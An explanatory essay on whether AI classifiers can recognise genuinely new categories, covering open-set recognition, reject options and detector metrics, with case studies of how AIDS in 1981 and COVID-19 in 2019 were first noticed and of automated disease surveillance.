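# Whether AI systems can recognize genuinely new phenomena instead of forcing them into familiar categories

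## What it means to recognize something new

Novelty recognition is the ability to notice that something belongs to none of the categories one has learned. It is a problem for artificial intelligence because most systems that classify things learn from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", scans marked with a diagnosis, or insects marked with a species name. No set of labels covers everything a system might encounter. Diseases appear that no doctor has described, as AIDS did in 1981, biologists collect species that have no name yet, and driverless cars meet situations that nobody planned for.

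An ordinary classifier must assign every input to one of a fixed list of categories, even when the input belongs to none of them. Engineers call this a closed-set classifier. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model trained on cats and dogs, which works as though no other classes existed.

Research on dropping that assumption has half a dozen names, and Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) complain in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* that thousands of papers have not produced a consistent definition of novelty. Two of the names are enough for most purposes. Open-set recognition means correctly classifying inputs from known categories while rejecting inputs from categories absent from training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different source or category than the training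 data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the main difference between the two fields lay in how researchers set up their tests.

### Noticing, identifying, acting

Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, imagine a robot that greets hotel guests by name. When a stranger walks in, the robot has to detect that the face matches none it has stored. It also has to work out whether the stranger is a new guest, a police officer or something else, such as a dog. In the meantime, it has to respond, perhaps by asking for a name or calling a member of staff.

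A system can manage one of these tasks and fail at the others. Flagging an input as unfamiliar takes only a comparison with what the model learned. Establishing that it is a new kind of thing usually takes several instances, because one odd image may come from a dirty lens, while forty odd images that resemble each other suggest a category. Liu and colleagues therefore have their agent group the flagged items into clusters, treat each cluster as a new class and, preferably, ask people to name it. *NovelCraft* (2022), a collection of test scenes containing unexpected objects such as jukeboxes, also treats detection and category discovery as separate tasks.

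A system can respond sensibly to something before identifying it. Liu and colleagues propose that a driverless car that meets an unknown object should by default slow down as soon as possible, then check whether the object moves and whether it is on the road. A classifier can by default abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer, or defer, which means passing the case to a human or another system. But every default response depends on the system flagging the case as unknown, so the car will not slow down if its software has already classified the object as a plastic bag.

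### New to whom?

Whether something is novel depends on who encounters it. Boult and colleagues distinguish novelty in the world, in the sensor readings, and in the internal state of the agent, meaning the system that has to respond. Something can be new in one of these but not in another. A transmission glitch can make a familiar scene look unprecedented ("faux" novelty), and a real change can fail to appear in the sensor readings ("imperceptible" novelty). The troublesome case for people who oversee such systems is "ignored" novelty, where the world or the sensor reading is new but the agent's state is not. Under these definitions, an input that the agent maps to a wrong known state is not novel to the agent. If the hotel robot greets the stranger with "Hi John", nothing inside the robot marks the event as unusual, and a supervisor who later reads the log finds an ordinary greeting.

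Ignoring novelty can be harmless. Boult and colleagues simulated a cart that balances a pole, and found that a well-tuned controller performed just as well after reasonable changes to gravity or the pole's length, even though it still assumed the old values. It failed more often under a steady sideways force. This raises the question of how different something must be before the difference matters. *NovPhy* (2023) reports that SAIL-ON, a research programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, defined novelty as a violation of the assumptions in an agent's model of the world. Almost anything can meet that definition. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives the example of an agent that assumes missiles fly at most 50 km and then meets one that flies 51 km, which is technically a novelty but most likely only a nuisance.

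A new thing is also different from a rare one. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chief executive's salary, which is far from everyone else's but not surprising. Similarly, a disease with six examples in the training data is rare, but it has a label, so a model can in principle give the right answer.

Some things are new only to the model. A fox is new to a classifier trained on cats and dogs, but people already know what it is. Similarly, a language model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, so an election held a month later is new to the model even though the result has been widely reported. Nothing in the classifier's own computation distinguishes a fox from an animal unknown to science. The difference appears when people try to identify the animal, since they can look up a fox in a field guide but would have to write the first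 description of an unknown species.

Finally, a familiar thing may look unfamiliar. Semantic shift is a change in what is shown, such as a category never seen in training. Covariate shift is a change in how a known category appears, such as when images come from a new camera or hospital. Valdenegro-Toro's example of covariate shift is a model trained on photographs of dogs that then receives drawings of dogs. Covariate shift changes $P(x)$, the distribution of inputs $x$, but not $P(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels $y$ given an input, so the correct label for each input stays the same.

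The line between the two shifts depends on the list of labels. Liu and colleagues describe a learner that encounters a tiger when its category "animal" contains only dogs and chickens. The tiger fits the existing category, so this can count as covariate shift. If the categories were "dog" and "chicken", the tiger would belong to neither. The first case calls for teaching the model that the category includes this new appearance, and the second calls for adding a category. A detector that only flags the tiger as unfamiliar doesn't show which remedy is needed.

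### Why a classifier has no "none of these"

For each of its $K$ categories a classifier computes a raw number called a logit. The usual last step is the softmax formula, which turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Each $p_i$ is positive, and together they sum to one over the known categories, which leaves no probability for anything else. Suppose a photograph of a cat produces the logits 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Softmax gives "cat" a probability of $e^4/(e^4+e^1)$, about 95%. If a photograph of a fox produces 1 and −2, the evidence for both categories is much weaker, but softmax still gives "cat" about 95% because only the difference between the logits matters. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. The probabilities therefore don't reflect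 the low overall level of the logits, which might have indicated that the fox was neither a cat nor a dog.

*Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) writes the softmax output as a probability conditional on the input belonging to a known class. In this notation, the 95% is the probability of "cat" given that the animal is a cat or a dog. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) likewise objects that, for radio signals, forcing the numbers to sum to one is reasonable only if the listed classes are exhaustive. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) tested a network trained on a thousand image categories with pictures from outside those categories. It classified a picture of rocks as a baseball and an unlisted fish as a hammerhead shark.

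Bendale and Boult accept adding a category called "other" for things the designers can foresee, but object that nobody can collect examples of every unknown. Valdenegro-Toro adds that a detector trained on one collection of images from outside the known categories tends to do well on that collection but badly on other kinds of outside images.

Vision-language models train on images together with text and can match pictures to words, so a user can change the list by typing in new category names. But when CLIP, the most widely used of these models in this research, scores a picture with a softmax over those names, it still gives the fox one of them.

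### Chow's reject rule

The oldest remedy is to leave the classifier unchanged but let it decline to classify an input. C. K. Chow worked out the theory in 1957 and in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) state the rule in its modern form: the classifier gives the most probable category if its probability reaches a threshold $t$, and otherwise rejects the input, which in practice often means passing it to a person.

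The rejection threshold depends on the penalties for wrong answers and rejections. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of $c$. If the top category has probability $p$, the expected penalty for answering is $1-p$, so rejecting is better whenever $1-p$ exceeds $c$. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the result as rejecting when the top probability is at most $1-c$. If the penalty for getting a second opinion from a radiologist is a tenth of the penalty for a misdiagnosis, the machine should answer only when its top probability is above 90%. A higher threshold reduces errors but increases rejections.

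Chow's rule is optimal only if, as Chow assumed, all classes and probabilities are known beforehand, as Dalitz explains in *kNN Confidence and Rejection*. The fox breaks this condition, and its 95% probability passes a 90% threshold. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) separate two reasons for rejecting an input. Ambiguity rejection, which Chow's rule was made for, deals with inputs for which the model cannot settle on the right answer, such as a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. Novelty rejection deals with inputs too unlike anything in the training data. Bendale and Boult found that a threshold on softmax probabilities also helped somewhat with unknown classes, but only a small fraction of unknown inputs had the low probabilities that the method relies on.

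Conformal prediction, a statistical technique from the 1990s, can produce separate outputs for ambiguity and novelty. For each possible label, it calculates what share of all the examples, including the new one, would look at least as strange as the new one if that label were right. It keeps the labels whose share exceeds a chosen level. With two categories, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat one remaining label as an answer, two as an ambiguity rejection, and none as a novelty rejection. The method has a proven error rate, but the proof assumes that every order of the old and new examples was equally likely, and the arrival of a new kind of thing violates that assumption. An empty result is therefore a useful hint of novelty, but the guarantee does not cover new kinds of things such as the fox.

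### Measuring a detector

Most detection methods give each input a novelty score and flag the input as unknown if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of new inputs that the method flags, and the false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either.

Researchers who want one figure for all thresholds use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of new items correctly flagged against the share of familiar items wrongly flagged. It equals the chance that a random new item scores as more novel than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. If two new items score 0.9 and 0.4 and three familiar ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the new item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 83%. The result depends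 on which new and familiar items are compared. Valdenegro-Toro notes that inputs far from the training data are very easy to detect and that those close to it are easily confused with familiar ones, so a high AUROC for telling cats from trucks is little evidence that a system can tell cats from foxes.

None of these measures includes the base rate, the share of all inputs that are new, which can decide whether a detector is useful in practice. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 inputs are new, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 9 or 10 of the new inputs and about 5,000 of the familiar ones. Roughly one alarm in 530 is real, and checking them all at two minutes each would take more than 160 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 10,500. The detector still cuts the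 number of inputs to search from 100,000 to about 5,000, but a person checking them will see hundreds of false alarms in a row and may well stop before reaching a real one.

### Red spades and black hearts

People also force the unfamiliar into known categories. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. A tachistoscope, a device that shows a picture for a precisely timed instant, presented each card three times at 10 milliseconds, then three times at 30, and so on up to one second, until the student had named it correctly twice in a row. After every exposure, the students reported whatever they saw or thought they saw.

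The 28 students recognized normal cards at 28 milliseconds on average and altered cards at 114. By 350 milliseconds they had named every normal card, but a tenth of the altered ones remained unrecognized after a second. At least once, 27 of the 28 described an altered card as an ordinary one, often confidently. They called the red six of spades a normal six of spades or a six of hearts, for example, and one student called the black three of hearts a three of spades 44 times in a row.

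Other responses were compromises. Half of the students gave red spades and clubs an in-between description, such as purple, rusty black, or "the six of clubs illuminated by red light". Only 15% did so for normal red cards, which had the same paint. Sixteen students at times could not make out the card at all, and one was no longer sure what a spade looked like. Some reported that something was wrong before they could tell what, and six focused on the position of the symbols, which was in fact a correct clue. Four of those six went on to identify their card. They noticed a problem before they identified the card, and a machine would have to do so in the same order.

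Experience with altered cards helped students recognize them faster, but practice on normal cards did not. Students needed 360 milliseconds if their first card was altered, and 84 if they had already seen two or three altered cards. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall average of 114, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

Bruner and Postman's conclusion that perceivers resist the unexpected is now in doubt. Horner and Tung (2011) re-examined the experiment in *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn* and judged their findings inconsistent with resistance to incongruity. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *On the Perception of Incongruity*, lists their study as the only replication and grades the outcome as mixed. The cards in the experiment were also only mildly novel, since each paired a known colour with a known suit in a new way, and the students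 had fractions of a second to look. Unlike a closed-set classifier, though, the students could report that they could not tell what the card was.

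## AIDS in 1981: how a new disease was noticed

AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys cells the immune system depends on. People with AIDS get infections and cancers that a healthy immune system usually controls. These illnesses were already known in 1981, so a doctor could diagnose a patient correctly without suspecting a new disease. The cases raised suspicion because the patients had no known reason for a weak immune system and because there were more of them than expected.

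### Five patients in Los Angeles

Between October 1980 and May 1981, doctors at three Los Angeles hospitals treated five men, aged 29 to 36, for *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that rarely affects people with working immune systems. Michael Gottlieb, an immunologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and colleagues described the cases in *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981). The report appeared on 5 June in MMWR, the weekly bulletin of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency. Lung biopsies had confirmed the diagnosis in all five men, and two had died. The five also had a yeast infection of the mouth or throat and signs of cytomegalovirus, a very common virus.

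Doctors already knew all of these infections, but it was odd to see them in these men. Four had been healthy until the months before, and the fifth had been treated three years earlier for Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. His treatment had succeeded and the post-mortem found no trace of the cancer, which made it a weak explanation for his infections. In laboratory tests, immune cells from three of the men barely responded to substances that normally make such cells multiply.

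All five were gay, but they did not know each other and had no known contacts in common. The bulletin's editors called the pneumonia "unusual" in previously healthy people and suggested that a shared exposure had damaged the men's immunity, but they did not announce a new disease. In AJMC's *A Q&A With HIV/AIDS Pioneer Dr Michael Gottlieb* (2021), Gottlieb said that the cases had been strikingly different from anything he knew, but that he had not foreseen what they implied.

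### A drug with only one supplier

The editors could call the cases unusual because the CDC knew what typical cases of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia looked like from supplying pentamidine, a drug that treats it. So few patients needed pentamidine that no company sold it in the United States, and from November 1967 the CDC was the only supplier. Doctors had to request the drug from the agency, which routinely collected data on each patient's underlying condition.

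*Pneumocystis carinii pneumonia in the United States* (Walzer, Perl and Krogstad, 1974) describes 194 confirmed cases from a three-year period. Almost all the patients had a serious underlying disease and a suppressed immune system. Only one had no known underlying condition, according to the CDC task force set up in the summer of 1981.

In *Epidemiologic Aspects of the Current Outbreak of Kaposi's Sarcoma and Opportunistic Infections* (1982), the task force counted the later requests. From January 1976 to June 1980, the CDC received one questionable request for an adult without an underlying disorder. In the second half of 1980, it received nine. In 1981, up to about November, 42 of the 114 requests for adults (37%) were for men without an underlying disorder. The pattern had therefore changed by the end of 1980, months before the Los Angeles report.

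Sandy Ford, the technician who handled the requests, noticed the change before anyone published these counts. According to her obituary, *In Memoriam* (2016), she saw requests rise in early 1981, and they were for adult men rather than the children she was used to. One New York doctor asked for a second course because the first had not worked, which had never happened before. Two weeks later, another told her about five men who had both the pneumonia and Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer. Ford, who had no formal training in medical science, told her supervisor.

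Accounts of the order of events differ. Harold Jaffe, a member of the task force, recalled in CDC's *Defining Moments in MMWR History* (2017) that staff searched the requests after hearing about the Los Angeles cases. But in an earlier account, he and James Curran, who led the task force, wrote that the drug service's division was already worried by then (Curran and Jaffe, in *AIDS*, 2011). Both versions can be true if Ford raised the alarm first and staff searched the requests systematically later.

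Nobody had designed the drug service to find new diseases. If ordinary pharmacies had stocked pentamidine, the requests would have been spread over many hospitals, each with one or two puzzling patients. If the CDC had recorded the diagnosis but not the underlying condition, the rise would have looked like more cases of a familiar pneumonia. Even with both recorded, someone had to see that the missing underlying condition mattered and have a supervisor who would listen.

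The Los Angeles doctors reached the CDC separately, through Wayne Shandera, a CDC officer posted to the county health department. He helped them write up the cases, and they submitted the report in early May. According to MMWR's *First Report of AIDS* (2001), the editors then sent it to the agency's experts in parasitic and sexually transmitted diseases. The parasitic disease specialists' division also ran the drug service. The first peer-reviewed article on the disease appeared four months after the bulletin.

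### The skin cancer cases

On the day the report came out, Friedman-Kien, a New York dermatologist, telephoned the CDC with news of 30 cases of Kaposi's sarcoma diagnosed in the city over two years. An internal memo, CDC's *Kaposi's Sarcoma in Male Homosexuals* (1981), records that all 30 patients were gay men and had responded poorly to skin tests of immune function. Some also had *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. At a meeting on 10 June, Gordon, a CDC doctor, argued that immune suppression was what the cases had in common. Different specialists would normally treat a lung infection and a tumour, but the two now looked like effects of one underlying problem.

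MMWR's *Kaposi's Sarcoma and Pneumocystis Pneumonia Among Homosexual Men* (1981) followed on 3 July, with 26 cases of Kaposi's sarcoma in New York and California over 30 months. In the United States, the cancer mostly affected elderly men, who survived for 8 to 13 years on average. The 26 patients had an average age of 39, and eight had died within two years of diagnosis. Normal rates of the cancer were much less well recorded than those of the pneumonia. There were no accurate national figures, so the report relied on a New York University registry. The registry contained no cases in men under 50 at one hospital in the 1970s, and three at another between 1961 and 1979. The report also described ten more cases of the pneumonia in California.

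Anthony Fauci, who later led the US government's infectious disease institute, at first took the June report for a fluke or the effect of some drug the five men had taken. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, he recalls that the July report changed his mind. His first reaction was reasonable, since five cases from one city could have had a local explanation. Another 26 cases with a different diagnosis, most of them on the other side of the country, were much harder to explain that way.

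The task force first had to define a case. A patient had to have either Kaposi's sarcoma before the age of 60 or a life-threatening infection typical of people with weak immunity. The definition also required that no known illness or treatment explain the condition. By 10 November 1981 the task force had counted 159 cases and excluded 16 others because an earlier illness or treatment might have been responsible. It also asked doctors in 18 metropolitan areas about unreported cases, partly because the clustering might have reflected who was reporting. It found no new cases in the 15 areas outside New York and California.

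### Cases that doctors had already seen

Jaffe said in 2017 that physicians "had seen this disease for a while" before Gottlieb's group reported it. After the reports came out, doctors telephoned the CDC about earlier patients whose illness they had not understood. The earliest of the 159 cases dated from 1978. Bill Valenti, an American doctor, recalls in *Signs of AIDS Were There Before 1981* that a colleague had seen a case in Los Angeles in 1979, and that doctors at the time labelled such cases an obscure pneumonia. Valenti put his copy of the June report in a folder marked "Infectious Disease – Other". Kaposi's sarcoma could go undiagnosed because patients and doctors often mistook the skin lesions for something benign.

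Outbreaks involving the same kinds of infection also occurred in American monkeys from the late 1960s onwards, but nobody recognized a syndrome at the time. Hammett and Bronson (2016), who collected these outbreaks in *Unrecognized "AIDS" in monkeys, 1969-1980*, attribute this partly to a weak understanding of how such diseases work, and partly to the lack of evidence that retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, infected humans.

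The pentamidine requests were also an incomplete record of cases. By 1981 doctors usually tried another drug first, and only 43 of the 76 first episodes of pneumonia in the task force's count required pentamidine. The other 33 would not have appeared in Ford's files. The task force suspected that still more young men had received the first-choice drug without anyone identifying the microbe, so a case could go unrecognized if the treatment worked.

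AIDS was recognized quickly once the reports started, but by then the virus had already spread widely. Curran and Jaffe describe a study of stored blood samples from a group of gay men in San Francisco, which found that about 30% already carried HIV when the group's first AIDS cases appeared in 1981. Extrapolating that rate to the whole country would give 200,000 to 300,000 infected gay men. HIV can take years to make people ill, and until it did, neither a drug request nor a biopsy could reveal the infection.

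### A useful clue that also misled

All the early patients were gay men, which helped doctors connect cases among strangers but also steered the search for a cause towards things that gay men were thought to have in common. The CDC's June memo lists stimulant drugs, a medicine for intestinal parasites and a more virulent strain of cytomegalovirus. Another suspect was "poppers", inhaled nitrites that 86% of gay and bisexual men in a CDC clinic survey had used, compared with 15% of heterosexual men. But the task force recognized that men who used poppers more often also had more sexual partners, so the drug might only be a marker for a sexually transmitted infection.

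Gottlieb later explained that cytomegalovirus was a result of the immune deficiency, not its cause. Jaffe remembered that the CDC had considered a new infectious agent from the start, but doctors already knew most of the early candidates. Researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris described the virus in May 1983, almost two years after the first report. The CDC and other agencies had already published advice on prevention in March 1983, which Curran and Jaffe judge essentially correct.

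Some investigators called the disease GRID, for gay-related immune deficiency. Gottlieb originally used that name because his first patients were gay, according to the Daily Bruin (2006), a student newspaper. This fits poorly with his 2021 statement that the public, not infectious disease clinicians, had characterized it as a gay disease. The CDC rejected the name because it knew of no epidemic that had stayed within a single community, Curran explained in the Frontline interview *Jim Curran*.

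Evidence against the name appeared within the first year. One of the 159 patients the task force counted was a woman, and 12 of the 148 men whose sexual orientation was known were heterosexual. Curran recalls that many people still denied the disease could spread between men and women. Opinion shifted after July 1982, when the CDC reported three cases in people with haemophilia, who received clotting products pooled from the blood of thousands of donors. The agency adopted the name AIDS soon afterwards.

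The CDC's categories could also do harm. In 1982 the agency identified recent Haitian migrants as a group at increased risk. Curran and Jaffe defend this as accurate and necessary but acknowledge that it added to the stigma the migrants faced. Most of those cases turned out to be explained by heterosexual transmission, so neither being Haitian nor being gay was the cause of the disease.

### Right about every patient

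Suppose a hospital in 1981 had used a closed-set classifier trained on every diagnosis then known. It should have returned "*Pneumocystis* pneumonia" for the biopsies of the five Los Angeles men and "Kaposi's sarcoma" for the 26 men in the July report. All 31 answers would have been correct, and an audit against the pathologists' findings would have shown perfect accuracy, even though the classifier had missed AIDS.

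The patients' diagnoses were correct, whereas a cat-and-dog classifier that labels a fox as a cat is wrong. A novelty score computed from the biopsies would not have helped, because the tissue looked like that of other patients with the same infection. A good detector should have scored it as familiar.

Giving the system each patient's medical history would have helped somewhat. "*Pneumocystis* pneumonia, no known cause" is a strange combination of familiar parts, like the red six of spades in Bruner and Postman's experiment. But it had occurred before, and a single case might only mean that doctors had overlooked a cancer. A system that judges each patient separately would give the ninth such case the same score as the first. What changed was a proportion:

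$$P(\text{no known cause} \mid \textit{Pneumocystis}\text{ pneumonia})$$

The proportion was about 1 in 194 in the 1974 study and 42 in 114 among the adult pentamidine requests of 1981. The two groups are not strictly comparable, since the first included children, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. A system can estimate this proportion only by combining many patients' files.

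A simple program could have done the counting. The CDC had received one unexplained adult request in nine half-years, then nine in a single half-year. Even if the true earlier rate had been ten times higher, nine or more would occur by chance in fewer than three half-years in a million, assuming the requests were independent. A program that monitored 10,000 combinations of diagnosis and circumstance, and flagged only counts this improbable, would have raised less than one false alarm in fifteen years on average.

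That calculation relies on hindsight, because it starts from the combination that turned out to matter. It also requires a national record in which someone had thought to include the cause. No such record existed for Kaposi's sarcoma, and the CDC learned of the 30 New York cases because a dermatologist called.

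## Unexplained pneumonia: from Wuhan in 2019 to automated screening in Shanghai

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus that began infecting people in the Chinese city of Wuhan in late 2019. Unlike doctors in 1981, the doctors who saw its first patients had laboratories that could read a virus's genes within days and a national reporting category for "pneumonia of unknown etiology", meaning unknown cause. China created the category in 2004, after an outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, killed nearly 800 people. Even so, it was individual doctors who raised the alarm.

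### Three weeks in December

The first patients entered hospital on 10 December 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A timeline of COVID-19’s first weeks in Wuhan* (2021), which follows a reconstruction by the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey. On 18 December Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at the Central Hospital of Wuhan, treated a 65-year-old deliveryman from the Huanan market, which sold seafood and live animals. A scan showed infection in both lungs, and neither antibiotics nor influenza drugs cleared it. On 24 December the hospital sent fluid from his lungs to Vision Medicals, a genomics company in Guangzhou.

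Zhang Jixian, head of respiratory medicine at another Wuhan hospital, became suspicious without any genetic evidence. On 27 December, scans of a married couple showed similar hazy patches in their lungs. Zhang insisted on scanning their son, who had no symptoms of pneumonia, and his lungs had the patches too. A worker from the market also had them. Many infections can cause such patches in one person, but finding them in three members of a household, including a man who felt well, suggested something contagious. Zhang reported the four cases, and the hospital warned the district health authorities of a new viral disease.

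By 29 December the hospital had three more patients with ties to the market, and one of its vice presidents learned that two other hospitals had similar cases. The next day the city's health commission ordered hospitals to report all such patients. Its notice leaked online within minutes. The first public statement, on 31 December, reported 27 cases.

The market helped doctors connect patients who were strangers to each other, as sexual orientation had in 1981, but both times patients without the link were easier to miss. Patients with a link to the market or to another case could more easily meet the authorities' temporary definition of a probable case. When Zhongnan Hospital searched its records on 31 December, it found two patients who had never worked at the market, and three members of one family with no ties to the market followed on 3 January. Worobey argues in *Dissecting the early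 COVID-19 cases in Wuhan* that the definition cannot explain why so many of the earliest cases had links to the market.

### Three laboratories, two answers

An ordinary laboratory test for pneumonia checks for one known germ. Early patients in Wuhan tested negative for 26 common ones. Unlike a softmax classifier, a set of separate tests can therefore return "none of these", but that result doesn't identify the germ. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Coronavirus from Patients with Pneumonia in China, 2019*, identified it by unbiased sequencing, which reads whatever genetic material a sample contains rather than testing for specific germs.

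Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) reports that private companies had already sequenced the virus. Vision Medicals had most of the genome by 27 December. It telephoned the hospital, instead of sending a written result, to say that this was a new coronavirus. BGI finished on 29 December and found a previously unseen coronavirus about 80% similar to the SARS virus. But CapitalBio Medlab in Beijing, which had a sample from a different patient, reported SARS itself. A sequencing expert told Caixin that the mistake may have come from a limited gene database or from not repeating the test. If the database was to blame, CapitalBio made the same error as a closed-set classifier by reporting the closest match on its list.

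CapitalBio's mistaken SARS result was the one that alarmed the public. On the evening of 30 December, Li Wenliang and several other Wuhan doctors privately sent it to friends and colleagues as a warning, and their messages spread widely online. The authorities later punished Li and two others for "spreading rumors". Mistaking the virus for SARS still prompted roughly the right precautions, but the same kind of error would have reassured people if the nearest match in the database had been a coronavirus that causes colds.

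The correct answers had less effect. BGI handled many sequencing orders a day, and a source there said the company did not know that the virus had made many people ill. According to documents reviewed by The Wall Street Journal, a researcher in Beijing uploaded a nearly complete sequence of the virus to a US government database on 28 December, while Chinese officials were still describing a pneumonia of unknown cause. On 1 January a provincial official told one company to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those it had. Two days later the National Health Commission banned institutions from publishing anything about the disease. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, defied that order and released the genome on 11 January. Zhang Jixian's hospital had warned on 27 December that the virus probably spread from person to person, but the government did not confirm this until 20 January.

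### Why the reporting category failed

The 2004 rules set out an official way for doctors to defer to specialists. Doctors had to report any patient without a clear diagnosis who had a fever above 38 °C, signs of pneumonia on an X-ray or scan, a normal or low white blood cell count, and no improvement after three to five days of standard drugs.

The specialists mostly checked for diseases they already knew. *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology* (Xiang, Havers and colleagues, 2013) examined the system's first nine years. Laboratories had to test for SARS and H5N1 bird flu, and from late 2012 for MERS, another coronavirus disease. If the SARS and H5N1 tests were negative and there was no other diagnosis, officials filed the case under "disease of other unknown cause" and stopped investigating. Clusters of linked cases could still go to the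 national laboratory, but a lone patient with a new virus would have remained undiagnosed. Of 1,016 reported patients, 39 had H5N1, none had SARS, and 744 never received a clear diagnosis.

Doctors also had little reason to take part. When they reported a case, they had to collect specimens, brief expert committees and move the patient to an isolation ward, and in return they learned only whether the patient had SARS or bird flu. In most months, doctors nationwide filed fewer than ten reports.

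*Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* (Xiang, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2016 study in which trained staff read the admission records of two hospitals in Anhui province every day for three months. Of 2,619 patients with acute respiratory infections, 335 met the definition of unexplained pneumonia. Doctors had reported none of them to the national system, and in 76% of the interviews about these cases, the doctor had not known that the system existed.

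Better training alone would have run into the base-rate problem. Xiang and Song's team estimated that full reporting from China's more than 20,000 hospitals would produce hundreds of thousands of cases a year, far more than laboratories could investigate. During an outbreak of H7N9 bird flu in 2013, officials had let doctors report cases without committee approval. They received 1,118 reports in five weeks, more than in the previous nine years, and soon restored the old procedure because laboratories could not keep up.

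The category did play some part in 2019. *Epidemiology of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* cites a study in which Wuhan hospitals found the first four cases on 29 December by monitoring for "unexplained pneumonia". But patients had been in hospital since 10 December, and Zhang Jixian had reported a cluster on the 27th. The category more plausibly gave officials a definition for their search after doctors had noticed something unusual. Worobey concludes that such a surveillance system fails unless doctors use it and local authorities share data quickly, though he commends China for having one, since most countries do not.

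### What HealthMap, BlueDot and ProMED picked up

Some accounts of the pandemic credit artificial intelligence, usually HealthMap or BlueDot, with finding the outbreak before health authorities did. HealthMap, which Boston Children's Hospital launched in 2006, automatically collects news and official alerts about disease. BlueDot is a Canadian company whose software, according to *Geographical tracking and mapping of coronavirus disease COVID-19*, searches news in 65 languages, as well as blogs, airline ticketing data and reports on animal disease. Its epidemiologists check the results before clients see them. A third system, ProMED, relies mainly on a worldwide network of experts who have shared outbreak reports since 1994.

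*Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020) compared ProMED, HealthMap and PADI-web, a French system for animal diseases. ProMED reported first, on 30 December, drawing on a Chinese online source. HealthMap and PADI-web, which are more automated, each found their first news items on 31 December, the day of Wuhan's public statement. The Associated Press gave a slightly different order in February 2020. It reported that HealthMap's alert went out late on 30 December, Boston time, about half an hour before ProMED's, but that a ProMED editor had begun work hours earlier, after a contact sent her a post about the leaked Wuhan notice. BlueDot alerted its clients on 31 December.

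None of them recognized how serious the outbreak was. The Associated Press reported that HealthMap rated its alert 3 out of 5. ProMED titled its post "undiagnosed pneumonia" and marked it as a request for information. BlueDot's founder, Kamran Khan, later said the company had noticed similarities to SARS but had not known the outbreak would become a pandemic. These judgements were reasonable, because 27 cases of pneumonia in a city of 11 million could have remained a small outbreak.

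The systems also depended on people who had already noticed that the illness was new. The systems had no access to scans, patient records or gene sequences, and the texts they found already described the illness as unexplained. Valentin and colleagues counted the terms for the disease in articles that PADI-web collected between 31 December and 8 January. About 58% were variants of "pneumonia", and 29% were words such as "mystery", "unknown" and "unexplained".

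PADI-web searches for both symptoms and the names of known animal diseases, and the disease names unexpectedly led it to 45% of the 275 relevant articles it had collected by 26 January. Many of those articles compared the outbreak with bird flu or swine fever, and 50 of the 275 mentioned that doctors had ruled out bird flu. A search for known diseases can therefore find a new one if journalists name the diseases that have been ruled out.

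The software shortened the time it took a report from Wuhan to reach readers in Boston or Toronto, which was useful when officials were restricting information. But it was at most a day ahead of the public statement, and Vision Medicals had already telephoned the hospital on 27 December. If nobody had leaked the notice, the systems would have had even less to find.

### How Shanghai screens for unexplained pneumonia

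A newer approach is to search patient records. In the China Youth Daily report *如何更早发现不明原因肺炎？* ("How can unexplained pneumonia be found earlier?"), Liu (2026) describes a system that Shanghai began developing in 2024. The system uses data from software that the national disease control agency has installed in more than 50,000 medical institutions across China. The software copies data from hospital information systems, and language-processing models extract information about infectious diseases from doctors' notes. Doctors therefore don't have to know the reporting rules or fill in a form.

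Shanghai's system works in three steps: find risky cases, assess them, and then either exclude or respond to them. AI is used mainly in the first step, where it applies more than 20 risk labels, such as signs of pneumonia, clusters in a family or workplace, and recent time spent in an area with a known outbreak. If several people at one address seek care within a certain period and have pneumonia with no identified germ, the system alerts the doctor and the disease control centre, even if the patients went to different hospitals with different symptoms. Staff usually have the first test results for germs within 24 hours and finish a preliminary investigation in three days on average.

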